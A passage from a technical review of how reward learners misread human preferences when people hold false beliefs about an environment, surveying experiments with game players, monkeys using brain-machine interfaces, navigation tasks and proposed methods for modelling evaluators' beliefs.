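Changing what people believe about an environment almost certainly changes the feedback they give. The elf trial provides the strongest evidence, and the driving study found a similar effect with a gentler manipulation and a different kind of belief. The driving study is also the only evidence from an independent team, since the elf trial and the coffee study both come from Yu Zhang's group at Arizona State University.

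The evidence that a learner then infers the wrong preference from real people's feedback is much weaker, since it rests on 24 people and a robot whose appearance changed their preferences as well as their beliefs. The distortion formula partly fills this gap, because there is now evidence that feedback follows people's beliefs. But the formula can't give the size of the error for people with ordinary misconceptions, who may hold them weakly and apply them inconsistently.

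A more direct test would change a belief in randomly chosen people, check that their goal stayed the same, train a reward learner on their feedback, and compare the inferred reward with the goal. Shaheen and colleagues have published their code and anonymised data, which provide much of the material for this test. Another team could take the feedback from people who read the warning, fit a reward learner that assumes the ground is stable, and see how strong a dislike of cliff edges it infers.

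## Recorded behaviour of people and animals with their own false beliefs

In the elf trial, Shaheen and colleagues knew which message each participant had read. When researchers haven't supplied the belief themselves, they have to infer it from behaviour, which requires knowing what the person or animal wants. They therefore set a task with an obvious goal, such as landing a spacecraft between two flags, and assume that the player shares it. Then they look for the beliefs that would make the recorded actions sensible. Because they assume a particular goal, they mistake an unusual preference for a false belief, which is the opposite of the error made by IRL that assumes correct beliefs.

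### Lunar Lander players

Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander with the landing site in one of nine places. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds without help, five at each site, and 45 with help. The researchers varied which came first. Seven numbers set the game's physics, including engine power and game speed. The researchers had no formula for the dynamics but could run the game at any setting, so they drew 100 settings at random. They then used inverse soft Q-learning, their method for estimating beliefs from tasks with known rewards, to infer from the unassisted rounds which settings the players seemed to be planning for.

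Game speed had much more influence on the results than the other six numbers. When the researchers varied only game speed, a speed slower than the real one best explained the players' actions. A slower game has weaker forces and slower motion, so a player who expected one would tend to brake too late in the real game.

Reddy and colleagues tested whether this estimate was useful, since nobody can compare it with what the players actually believed. For each key press, their software worked out where the craft would go next under the fitted dynamics, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that result in the real game. With this help, players succeeded more often (F(1,11) = 109.58) and crashed less (F(1,11) = 126.33). An F value compares the average change between conditions with how much that change varied from player to player, so values this large mean the benefit was very consistent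 across players. Players also rated the statement "My intended actions were carried out" at 5.25 out of 7 with help and 2.75 without.

The improvement is evidence for the fitted belief because the software had no information about where the player wanted to land. It could help only by translating key presses into the movements the player intended. If the estimate of the player's belief had been wrong in some arbitrary way, the software would have sent the craft to places the player did not intend, and the players would probably have done worse.

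But this evidence is indirect, since the correction also made the game easier. The craft's average speed fell by 30%, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84. Someone who understood the physics perfectly but reacted slowly would also benefit from a slower craft. Reddy and colleagues compared their help only with no help, so we don't know whether slowing the craft without estimating the players' beliefs would have worked as well.

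Slow reactions could produce the same fitted belief. Suppose the craft falls at 5 metres per second and the player should fire the engine 2 seconds before landing, at a height of 10 metres. A player who reacts 0.4 seconds late fires at 8 metres. A player with instant reactions who thinks the craft falls at only 4 metres per second also fires at 8 metres. A researcher could tell them apart with a manoeuvre that must begin 4 seconds before landing, at 20 metres. The slow player would start at 18 metres and the mistaken one at 16.

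Reddy and colleagues fitted a model to each player's rounds and found that it matched the one they had fitted to earlier players. A widely shared misunderstanding of gravity would explain the match, but so would the reaction-time limits that all players have.

An unusual goal seems a less likely explanation. Without help, players gave an average of 6.42 out of 7 to the statement that they understood how to complete the task, but only 4.58 to the statement that they intuitively understood the physics. However, the fit assumed that players cared about everything in the game's reward function, which also penalises speed and tilt. A player who wanted to land safely but didn't mind tilting would have looked slightly more mistaken about the physics than they were.

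Reddy and colleagues ran a reward learner only on simulated users, not on data from any of these human games. The distortion formula predicts that a standard learner would misread the players' crashes as a preference, but their experiments did not test this. The prediction also applies to slow reactions, because a learner that assumes perfect timing cannot easily account for late braking.

### Ten demonstrators and a cloned policy

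Hong and colleagues ran a reward learner on behaviour derived from people. Ten people, including members of the researchers' lab, played a version of Lunar Lander in which the pad could be in the middle or off to one side. The researchers pooled the recordings and trained a single policy to imitate them, using behaviour cloning. This policy replaced the human demonstrators. Unlike the recordings, it gives a probability for every action in any situation, which the researchers needed to calculate the policy divergence.

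When the pad was off to one side, the craft tended to crash before it had moved far enough across. Hong and colleagues attribute this to players not allowing properly for gravity. The mistake is about vertical movement, but the learner could adjust only the pad's horizontal position. For example, a craft drifting sideways at 1 metre per second needs 5 seconds in the air to reach a pad 5 metres away. If the player lets it fall too fast and it hits the ground after 4 seconds, it lands 1 metre short. A learner that assumes the pilot is skilled would take this as evidence that the pad was closer.

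Hong and colleagues varied how well the learner's model matched the demonstrator. The model acted like the cloned policy with probability α and like a near-optimal pilot otherwise, so setting α to 0 gave the usual assumption of skilled play. As α rose, the error in the inferred pad location fell, and small errors in the model never led to large errors in the location. In a second test, the model was always a near-optimal pilot, while the demonstrator's behaviour ranged from near-optimal to fully human. The error in the inferred location was related to the mismatch between model and demonstrator in a similar way.

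The good result at α = 1 was almost guaranteed, because the learner then had an exact copy of the demonstrator. The results at lower values are more informative. There, the usual assumption led to a larger error about what the demonstrator was aiming for, and even a partly correct model of human play reduced that error. The researchers observed this misreading, although the demonstrator was a copy of ten people's combined behaviour and not any one person.

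The experiment does not show that a false belief caused the misreading, because a policy cloned from human behaviour includes the effects of misjudged gravity, slow reactions and lack of practice, and using it in the learner's model corrects for all three. Hong and colleagues inferred the misjudged gravity from the flight paths and did not fit a belief to the data. Combining the recordings would also hide differences between people. If some players thought the engine was too strong and others too weak, the cloned policy would look erratic.

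### Monkeys moving a cursor

A brain-machine interface gives researchers much better information about both the true dynamics and the actions. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, recorded tens of neurons in the motor cortex of each of two rhesus monkeys. The interface turned this activity into movements of a cursor, which the monkeys steered to targets on a screen. The experimenters chose the dynamics themselves:

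xₜ = A xₜ₋₁ + B uₜ + b

Here x is the cursor's position and velocity, u is the neural activity, and A, B and b are fixed numbers. B determines how far and in which direction a spike from each neuron pushes the cursor. The experimenters knew these numbers exactly and recorded all the activity that moved the cursor.

The fitted internal model has the same form but its own values for A, B and b. It describes how the monkey seems to expect its neural activity to move the cursor, though this expectation need not be conscious. Visual information took at least 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded activity in one monkey and 133 in the other. Golub and colleagues assumed that the monkey uses its internal model to predict where the cursor has moved during this delay, then aims straight at the target from there. In support of this, the monkeys' commands pointed closest to the target when measured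 from the cursor's current position rather than the position the monkey had last seen.

Both monkeys succeeded on nearly every trial, usually in less than a second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout route. On trials not used for fitting, the fitted internal model explained about 65% of the cursor's errors (70% for one monkey and 59% for the other). For example, if the cursor was heading 20 degrees off target on average, the same neural activity would have sent it only about 7 degrees off under the dynamics the monkey seemed to expect. Part of this reduction in error came from the model carrying velocity over from one moment to the next. A version that used only the neural activity at each moment explained 54% and 46% of the errors in the two monkeys' unsmoothed commands.

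Golub and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- The monkeys might have been unable to produce the activity needed for some directions. In fact, the gaps between the directions they produced were typically less than a quarter of a degree.
- Random fluctuations shared between neurons might have made a fitted model look better than the real dynamics. The researchers simulated monkeys with correct internal models and realistic noise, and found the opposite: the real dynamics gave smaller errors than the fitted model.
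- The fitting method might have found patterns in noise. When the researchers scrambled the neural activity in a way that left the cursor's movements unchanged, the fitted models no longer explained the errors.
- The monkeys might have lost interest on the roundabout trials. But their neural activity on those trials still pointed at the target according to the fitted model.

The monkey's roundabout route matters most for reward inference, because a learner that assumed the monkey's beliefs were correct could easily take the route as a sign that the monkey didn't much want to reach the target.

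The cursor's movements alone did not reveal the false belief. When Golub and colleagues fitted internal models to those movements instead of the neural activity, the models explained none of the errors. This can happen because different patterns of activity can move the cursor the same way even when the monkey expects them to move it differently. Suppose each spike from either of two neurons pushes the cursor 1 unit to the right, but in the monkey's internal model the first neuron pushes it 2 units and the second has no effect. Two spikes from the first neuron, two from the second, or one from each all move the cursor 2 units, but the monkey would expect 4, 0 and 2 units respectively.

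This result also weakens the objection that the monkeys preferred curved routes. A consistent preference for veering to one side would have shown up in the cursor's movements, but fitting models to those movements revealed nothing useful. The result is discouraging, though, for anyone hoping to correct a reward learner using only recorded movements.

According to the fitted models, the cursor also moved faster than the monkeys intended while they were trying to hold it still, and more slowly than they intended on the way to a target. A reward learner that took these speeds as deliberate might infer that the monkeys cared little about keeping the cursor still and disliked effort, much as it might wrongly infer a dislike of effort in someone who overestimates a thruster. Golub and colleagues did not run a reward learner, so this too is only a prediction.

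In 36 experiments with one monkey, the researchers also changed how some of the neurons moved the cursor. The fitted internal model gradually shifted towards the new dynamics, and shifted back when the researchers restored the old ones. A fixed motor habit or a quirk of the fitting method would not explain these shifts. But the model never completely matched the real dynamics, and before the change it had been stable but partly wrong. Perhaps the monkey had little reason to improve its model further, since it could correct the cursor by sight and nearly always succeeded.

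### Steering towards a target that disappears

In the firefly task, a target flashes briefly on the ground in a virtual world and then disappears, whereas the monkeys in the cursor task could see the cursor and the target throughout each trial. The person or animal has to steer to where the target was and stop close enough to earn a reward. There are no landmarks, so they have to keep track of their position from their sense of movement and their knowledge of the controls. When they stop in the wrong place, they may have misjudged the controls, misperceived their speed or decided that a closer attempt wasn't worth the effort.

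Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, developed a way to estimate the dynamics an animal assumes, its sensory noise and its rewards together. Inverse rational control assumes that an animal acts as well as it can given its own model of the world, which may be wrong. The method first trains a neural network on many versions of the task with different dynamics, noise and rewards, so that it can predict sensible steering for any combination. Nobody can record what the animal perceived, so the method samples many possible sequences of perceptions and calculates how likely the recorded steering would be given each one. It then adjusts the estimated dynamics, noise and rewards to make that steering more likely, and repeats the process until the estimates settle.

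The estimates closely matched the true values for simulated agents. Kwon and colleagues used simulated agents to check the method against known answers before applying it to animals, but those agents came from the same family of models that the method searches. They did not apply the method to any real animal, so they have no share of error to compare with Golub and colleagues' 65%. They also did not test any rival explanations.

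*Sensory Evidence Accumulation Using Optic Flow in a Naturalistic Navigation Task* describes people and macaques performing the real task. *Context-invariant beliefs are supported by dynamic reconfiguration of single unit functional connectivity* describes another experiment with macaques, in which researchers made the visual signs of movement 50 times sparser, so the animals had to depend much more on what they had learned about the joystick. Earlier studies found that untrained people in sparse scenes rely more on an expectation that they are moving slowly. Someone who underestimates their speed will tend to travel too far, and a learner that assumes the person's speed estimate is correct will place their goal beyond the real target.

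Misjudged controls can cause similar errors. The joystick study, *Influence of sensory modality and control dynamics on human path integration*, varied how sluggishly the controls responded. The researchers adjusted the top speed so that trips took about the same time under all the controls, which gave errors about as long to build up under sluggish controls as under responsive ones. Participants got no feedback about their accuracy. In the table, a gain of 1 means they went the right distance or turned through the right angle on average, and a lower gain means they fell short. The last column gives the average correlation between sluggishness and the distance errors that remained after allowing for the target's position.

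| What participants could sense | Distance gain | Angle gain | Correlation of distance error with sluggishness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movement of the seat only | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Visual motion only | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.37 |

With vision alone, someone steering to a target 4 metres away would stop at about 3.5 metres on average. They would tend to go further with sluggish controls than with responsive ones, even for the same target. The correlations suggest that the controls account for only about 13% to 27% of the remaining variation in distance. The study did not run a reward learner, but a standard one would presumably infer a goal short of the target, and different goals under different controls.

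People using unfamiliar controls do not always err to one side on average. In the sled experiment in *Internal models in active self-motion estimation*, misses to either side nearly cancelled out, but participants still missed the target on 25% of trials. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm might therefore underestimate how much they cared about accuracy.

A study of people following a moving target with a computer mouse comes closer to testing a standard learner. Straub and Rothkopf (2022), in *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics*, analysed data from three published experiments. One of their models makes the matched-dynamics assumption, that the person knows how the target moves, and infers how much they dislike effort. Another also allows for a false belief about the target's motion. For example, someone might think that a target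 moving at random has momentum, and so overshoot when it changes direction. The researchers report overwhelming evidence that their approach fits the data better than models of perception alone, but an effort cost could improve the fit even if people had no false beliefs. Comparing the effort costs that the two models infer from the same person is more relevant, because any difference would show how much of the apparent dislike of effort was due to the false belief.

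### How natural beliefs differ from planted ones

Unlike the simulated users with scrambled buttons, the monkeys had internal models accurate enough for them to reach nearly every target, and those models changed with experience. A learner that used only which target the cursor reached would have inferred the monkeys' goals correctly, but it would have been more likely to misjudge how much they cared about speed, effort and holding still.

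Beginners may be closer to the simulated users. Without help, the lander players rated the statement "I didn't crash" at 1.17 out of 7, and a learner that assumed they knew what they were doing could be badly wrong about what they wanted. They had only a few practice rounds, so it is unclear how much of this would disappear with experience. The comparison between monkeys and lander players is also rough, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in the amount of practice.

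False beliefs are one of several causes of the bad decisions in these records, whereas in a simulation researchers can make them the only systematic cause. About a third of the monkeys' aiming error remained after Golub and colleagues allowed for the fitted belief, and nobody has separated the effects of belief and reaction time for the lander players. A reward learner with a perfect estimate of someone's beliefs could therefore still misread their preferences.

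The 65% figure is a share of the error in aim, and the share of the error in an inferred reward could be quite different. If a monkey's false belief makes it miss some targets to the left and others to the right, the errors may cancel out when a learner infers one general preference, such as for one side of the screen, but they add up when the learner infers how much the monkey cares about accuracy.

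Researchers have more control over what people want than over what they naturally believe, so they can test a method of inferring goals by assigning people goals and checking whether the method recovers them. *Inferring control objectives in a virtual balancing task in humans and monkeys* describes a task that can be done in more than one way. The researchers told people which of two objectives to pursue, confirmed that the objective could be identified from their behaviour, and then used the same signs to infer the monkeys' objectives. The people had their own misunderstandings of the task, so the check included the effects of those misunderstandings. It supports the inference about the monkeys only to the extent that they misunderstand the task in the same ways as people.

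## Observations that separate a false belief from a preference

In the cliff example, the person makes an 8-step detour because they expect an average penalty of 10 from falls on the 4-step cliff route. That 10 could come from a 10% chance of a fall with a penalty of 100, which is what the person actually believes. It could equally come from a 1% chance of a fall with a penalty of 1,000, or from a 1% chance of a fall with a penalty of 100 plus a dislike of edges worth 9. Seeing the same choice on more evenings can't separate these explanations, so a useful observation has to change or measure one part of the 10 without changing the rest.

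### Changing the surroundings

Suppose somebody fences the edge and the person trusts the fence. As with the two planners in the cliff example, someone who was only avoiding falls will then take the cliff route, while someone who dislikes edges will keep making the detour. Adding the fence therefore reveals a dislike of edges, but it doesn't distinguish a false belief from an unusual dread of falling or from risk aversion, because none of these affects the route when nobody can fall.

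A fence can also mislead a researcher by changing the view. If someone avoids the route because the sight of the drop bothers them, they start using it once a solid fence hides the drop, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that they never disliked edges. A net below the path would leave the view mostly unchanged, but the person would have to know it was there. Some people might also take a new fence as a sign that the path is dangerous.

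Changing the starting point helps show where someone wants to be. The person who overestimated the craft's thrusters stopped at 8 from one side and at 12 from the other, whereas someone who wanted to be at 8 would stop there from both. But a person who understands the thrusters and dislikes effort would also stop at 8 and 12. A display showing where each push will take the craft would separate these two explanations, because it would correct the false belief without making pushing less tiring. In the cliff example, a new starting point that lengthens the detour shows how strongly the person avoids the cliff route but not why, because all the explanations predict that they will accept up to 10 extra steps.

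The person who thinks a door is painted on walks home by the corridor. If they see the door standing open with the street behind it, they should value it at −3 instead of −10 and use it with odds of about 403 to 1. Someone who had never considered the door should do the same, but someone who dislikes using it by 7 units should still favour the corridor. However, a person who only dislikes turning handles would also walk through the open door. Closing it again would separate this case from a false belief, because a person who has learned that the door works will go on using it, while one who dislikes handles will return to the corridor.

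### Changing or measuring the belief

Telling the person the true risk shows whether they make the detour because they hold a false belief or because they dread falling or dislike edges. Someone who had overestimated the risk and accepts that the chance is 1% should switch to the cliff route. Someone who already knew the chance should keep making the detour. The messages in the elf trial worked similarly.

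People may only partly believe what they hear. If the person in the cliff example settles on an estimate halfway between 1% and their own 10%, they still favour the detour by about 4.5 to 1, because the cliff route is the better choice only if their estimate is below 4%. A researcher who looked only at their usual route would see no change and might infer a real preference. How often they take each route is more informative, because they now take the cliff route about once in 5.5 evenings instead of once in 404.

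Others may do what they think the researcher wants. Using several cliffs with different true risks would help detect this. Someone who thought the risk was 10% and hears that it is 8% has learned that the cliff is safer than they thought, but should still take the detour with odds of about 55 to 1. If they switch to the cliff route anyway, they are probably treating the message as a hint about what the researcher wants.

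A researcher can instead ask for the person's estimate and give it to the learner. If the person states a chance q of falling, the learner solves −4 − qF = −14, so the inferred fall penalty F is 10/q. An answer of 10% gives the correct penalty of 100, while 5% gives 200 and 20% gives 50. These errors are much smaller than the one from using the true chance. But a person who answers "one in a thousand" because it sounds rare would raise the inferred penalty to 10,000, which is worse than not asking.

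The stated estimate may also differ from the one the person acts on. Someone who knows the chance is 1% but weighs it like 10%, as prospect theory allows, will answer correctly and appear to dread falling. Someone who dislikes edges may say 10% to justify the detour, and the learner will then miss a real preference. A wager is less prone to these errors. The researcher offers a choice between a small prize if the next walker slips and the same prize with a known probability, and looks for the probability at which the person is indifferent. The person's own dread of falling doesn't affect this choice, though some people would refuse to bet on an accident.

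Watching other people cross could also correct the belief. Suppose the person is as confident in the 10% estimate as if they had seen one fall in ten crossings. After they watch n safe crossings, their estimate is 1/(10 + n), so it reaches the 4% threshold after 15, which they could see in an afternoon on a busy path. If they were as confident as someone who had seen ten falls in a hundred crossings, they would need to see 150.

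Without watching others, they can learn only from their own crossings, the first of which comes after about 404 evenings on average. Each safe crossing makes the next a little more likely, but reaching the threshold takes about 770 evenings, or just over two years, even if they never fall. A person who always chose the option they thought best would never cross, so their estimate would never change.

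Watching other people cross may not correct the person's estimate of the risk. Even with a true risk of 1%, there is a 14% chance of at least one fall in 15 crossings, and seeing one would leave the person's estimate at 8%. The person may also think the people they watch are more sure-footed than themselves. And someone with a real dislike of edges might get used to them by watching, in which case a change of route would not show that a false belief had caused the detour.

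Robots can show people evidence they would otherwise miss. In *Getting to Know One Another*, Lee, Fong and colleagues (2020) studied a shopping task in which only the person knew the list, and neither the person nor the robot knew which items the other could pick up. The robot estimated what the person believed about its abilities and received a bonus for making that belief more accurate, so it had a reason to show the person what it couldn't do. From simulations and a study with 28 people, Lee and colleagues report more accurate beliefs about goals and abilities, and better task scores.

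| Test | Result if the belief is false | Result if the preference is real | What has to be true | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fence the cliff | The person takes the cliff route | Someone who dislikes edges keeps making the detour, but someone who dreads falls does not | The person trusts the fence | The fence hides the drop, or makes the path seem dangerous |
| Move the starting point | The stopping place moves with the start | The stopping place stays the same | The person misjudges the controls equally from each start | A real dislike of effort also moves the stopping place, and swapped directions can lead to the same wrong end from every start |
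| Open the door in view | The person uses the door, even after someone closes it again | The person keeps to the corridor | The person concludes that the door normally works | The person disliked only the handle, or thinks the door is open just for today |
| State the true risk | Choices shift by an amount that depends on the number | Choices stay the same | The person believes the number | The person obeys a supposed hint, or only half believes the number |
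| Ask for an estimate and use it in the learner | The inferred fall penalty drops to an ordinary level | The inferred penalty stays high | The person acts on the chance they state | The person justifies a dislike by naming a high risk, or is careless with small chances |
| Let the person watch others cross | Choices shift gradually as safe crossings add up | Choices stay the same | The person thinks the same risk applies to them | The person happens to see a fall, or gets used to edges |

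### Comparisons between clips

None of these tests directly measures how bad the person thinks a fall is. Comparisons between clips can do that, because a clip shows what happened as well as what the agent chose. Marklund and Van Roy assume that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return:

score = reward collected during the clip + V(final state)

V is the person's estimate of the reward still to come, which may rest on false beliefs. The larger the difference in score between the two clips, the more likely the person is to choose the higher-scoring one. The learner fits the reward function and V together, then discards V.

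Suppose two clips in the treasure grid end at the left edge, one after one step and the other after two. The person prefers the shorter clip whatever they believe about the walls, so the learner can infer the step penalty from this choice. A third clip also lasts one step but ends in the middle. A person who thinks the grid wraps around prefers the one-step clip that ends at the left edge. Since these two clips are equally long, the learner attributes the preference to V and doesn't infer a spurious goal at the left edge.

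The same approach separates how bad a person considers a fall from how likely they think it is. One clip shows a robot falling once and climbing back to the path. Another shows it reaching the same place safely after a long walk. If the person is indifferent between the clips when the walk takes 100 extra steps, they consider a fall as bad as 100 extra steps. Their estimate of how often robots fall does not affect this comparison.

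Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this works. Some reward function must describe the person's preferences over complete, endless futures, including gambles between them. The person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it, and one imagined policy and one set of transition probabilities must generate all those futures. Any reward function that, together with some V, explains all the choices then ranks futures as the person does. The imagined probabilities can be false, but they must imply that the effects of a clip eventually wear off. People are unlikely to believe this about a fatal fall.

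Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on their two simulated people with the same goal, only one of whom believed they could pass through walls. The learner recovered the shared reward from either person's choices, but needed about 15,000 comparisons of short clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At ten seconds per comparison, that would be about 42 hours of work for a grid of 25 squares. Larger differences in V slowed learning because they made the choices depend less on the reward inside the clip. Comparing clips that ended on the same square cancelled V and sped up learning.

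A common alternative in RLHF scores only the reward inside the clip and leaves out V. In one of Marklund and Van Roy's examples, one clip shows an action worth 0.5 and ends in a state worth −1, while the other shows an action worth 0 and ends in a state worth 1. The person prefers the second clip, by 1 to −0.5. If the data contain enough pairs like this, a learner that leaves out V will rank the worse action above the better one, even when the person's beliefs are correct.

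The method is vulnerable if people judge the agent's decisions instead of its results, and GeReL's rating formula assumes they do something like this. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people score each step by how good they think the action was, and hold false beliefs about the dynamics, even the bootstrapped model can recover the wrong reward. To test how people judge, an experimenter could show them two clips, one in which the robot pushes against the left wall without moving and one in which it waits there for the same time. If pushing and waiting have the same reward, a person who uses the bootstrapped return is indifferent. A person who judges decisions and believes in the wrap-around prefers the push, unless watching it fail changes their mind. Marklund and Van Roy's simulated people always chose as the learner assumed, so their results don't show how real people judge clips.

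### Modelling what the evaluator believes

An evaluator can also be wrong about what happened in the clip. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) cite an early experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was grasping a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. They propose that the learner should attribute the evaluator's approval to the grasp the evaluator thought they saw.

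In their model, the evaluator attaches a value to each feature of a behaviour. The behaviour's true worth is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the feature is present. The evaluator's feedback sums the same values, but weights each by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. If the learner knows those believed strengths, it can solve for the values and then use them to calculate the true worth of what happened.

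The cliff example fits this scheme with two features, steps and expected falls. The evaluator believes the cliff route has 4 steps and 0.1 expected falls, and scores it −14. They believe the safe route has 8 steps and no falls, and score it −8. These scores imply rewards of −1 per step and −100 per fall. If the true figure of 0.01 falls is used instead, the same scores imply −1,000 per fall. Asking the evaluator to estimate the risk is therefore a simple way to build a belief model.

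Two equations were enough here, but in general the learner needs varied feedback. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the evaluator's judgement of all possible behaviour if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations the evaluator has believed they saw. A weaker condition can be enough if the learner already knows something about the values. The evaluator can misread individual clips, but has to notice each important feature at least sometimes.

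One of their examples concerns a person who reviews computer code and misses a security vulnerability. If the reviewer never notices any vulnerabilities, their feedback is the same whether they hate vulnerabilities or love them, so even a learner with a perfect model of their beliefs can't infer which is true. It can if the data also include code in which the reviewer does notice a vulnerability. Suppose a vulnerability is worth −10 to them and valid code is worth 2. They give 2 to valid code whose vulnerability they missed, and −8 to similar code whose vulnerability they noticed. A learner that assumes they notice everything averages the two scores to −3, subtracts the 2 for valid code, and infers that a vulnerability is worth −5. A learner with the correct belief model infers −10.

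Researchers are unlikely to have an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs. Lang and Forré prove that a more flexible model also works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the exact model can, and if it also meets the condition for recovering the values. They suggest building one from a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, and using its internal activations as the features. To simulate the evaluator's beliefs, researchers could prompt the foundation model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They would fit the values to the simulated beliefs, then apply them to the full model's activations.

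Lang and Forré call simulating beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal, and they have not tested it. They point out that a prompt may change what a network writes without changing its internal activations. If that happened in the code example, the simulated reviewer would still register the vulnerability that the real reviewer missed, and the learner would again infer −5.

### Leaving out options the person may not have had

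If a person never considered the door, the learner is mistaken to include it among their options. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) compare the errors a learner can make when it doesn't know what a person could have done. For their proofs, they assume that people always choose the best of their options. A learner that assumes the person had more options than they did can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few will at worst learn nothing.

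If the learner leaves the door out of its model, it expects the person to take the corridor every evening, whatever the penalty on the door. Its estimate of the penalty therefore stays at the prior instead of growing with each evening of data. But the learner would find out just as little about someone who really hated the door.

People mostly demonstrate their good options, so waiting for them to show the others takes too long. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a person teaching a robot to carry a mug, who can tilt the mug or turn it over but strongly prefers to tilt it. The chance of seeing the mug turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%. Their method therefore generates alternatives by adding noise to each demonstration, or by finding similar paths that need fewer or steadier joystick movements. It then looks for a reward under which the demonstration scores higher than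 these alternatives.

Ten students used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks. In one, they had to carry a cup of coffee upright, but moving the arm across the table tilted the cup. A standard Bayesian IRL learner copied the tilting. The new method inferred that the students wanted the cup upright. Across the tasks, its estimates were closer to the true reward than the standard learner's.

The controls limited these students, but their best attempt still pointed towards their goal. The method can fail when a false belief makes someone do worse than chance. For example, the person in the corridor wants to reach the right end but confuses the two buttons. Random changes to their presses would move them further right than they went. Compared with those alternatives, the demonstration looks like a good attempt to reach the left end, so the learner infers that the left end is the goal.

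### Learning the bias from data

All these methods specify in advance how a person might be wrong. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn this from behaviour instead. They used a neural network to represent how a demonstrator turns a map and a reward function into behaviour. In one version, they trained the network on 7,000 simulated grids with known rewards, then held it fixed and searched for the rewards that best explained the behaviour on another 1,000. In the other, they knew none of the rewards, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

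Some of the simulated demonstrators had false beliefs about slipping. Overconfident demonstrators overestimated the probability of a move's most likely result, and underconfident ones underestimated it. "Noisy" demonstrators chose actions soft-optimally. The table shows the true reward a planner earned using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Demonstrator | Assume optimal choice | Assume Boltzmann-rational choice | Learn the bias, some rewards known | Learn the bias, no rewards known |
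|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| Overconfident, noisy | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Underconfident, noisy | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

Learning the bias did better on average, mainly because neither fixed assumption worked for every demonstrator. But for the four demonstrators with false beliefs about slipping, the version with known rewards never beat the better of the two fixed assumptions, and the other version beat that assumption by at most about 2 points. A learner with an exact planner and no allowance for false beliefs scored 97.5% with the overconfident demonstrator and 98.9% with the underconfident one, so the network's approximate planning lowered the score more than learning the bias raised it. With the noisy overconfident demonstrator,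 however, the exact planner scored only 8.7%. Shah and colleagues also suggest that finding the best square may be enough for a high score, so a greatly exaggerated penalty elsewhere might not lower it.

When they left out both the known rewards and the initial training on optimal behaviour, the average score fell to 2.6%. Armstrong and Mindermann had argued in 2018 that behaviour alone cannot determine both what people want and how they plan. As Shah and colleagues explain, for any reward one can imagine a planner that ignores it and always produces the observed behaviour. Assuming soft-optimal choice rules out such planners, but by the theorem of Cao and colleagues, with T_H in place of T, every possible belief about the dynamics still has a reward that explains the behaviour. Researchers can exclude some of these explanations by using more than behaviour in a single setting, such as tasks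 with known goals (as in the two-stage method of Reddy and colleagues), stated beliefs and interventions such as the fence. This extra information helps only under further assumptions. Depending on the test, the person must have the assigned goal and plan the same way in the next task, act on the risk they state, or see the fence as changing only the chance of a fall. Researchers can test each assumption, but only with another experiment that needs its own assumptions. They can still make a false belief by far the most likely explanation by using tests that fail for different reasons. For example, a dislike of edges could make someone exaggerate the risk when asked, but it wouldn't make them take the cliff route after hearing that the risk is 1% and keep to the detour after hearing that it is 8%.
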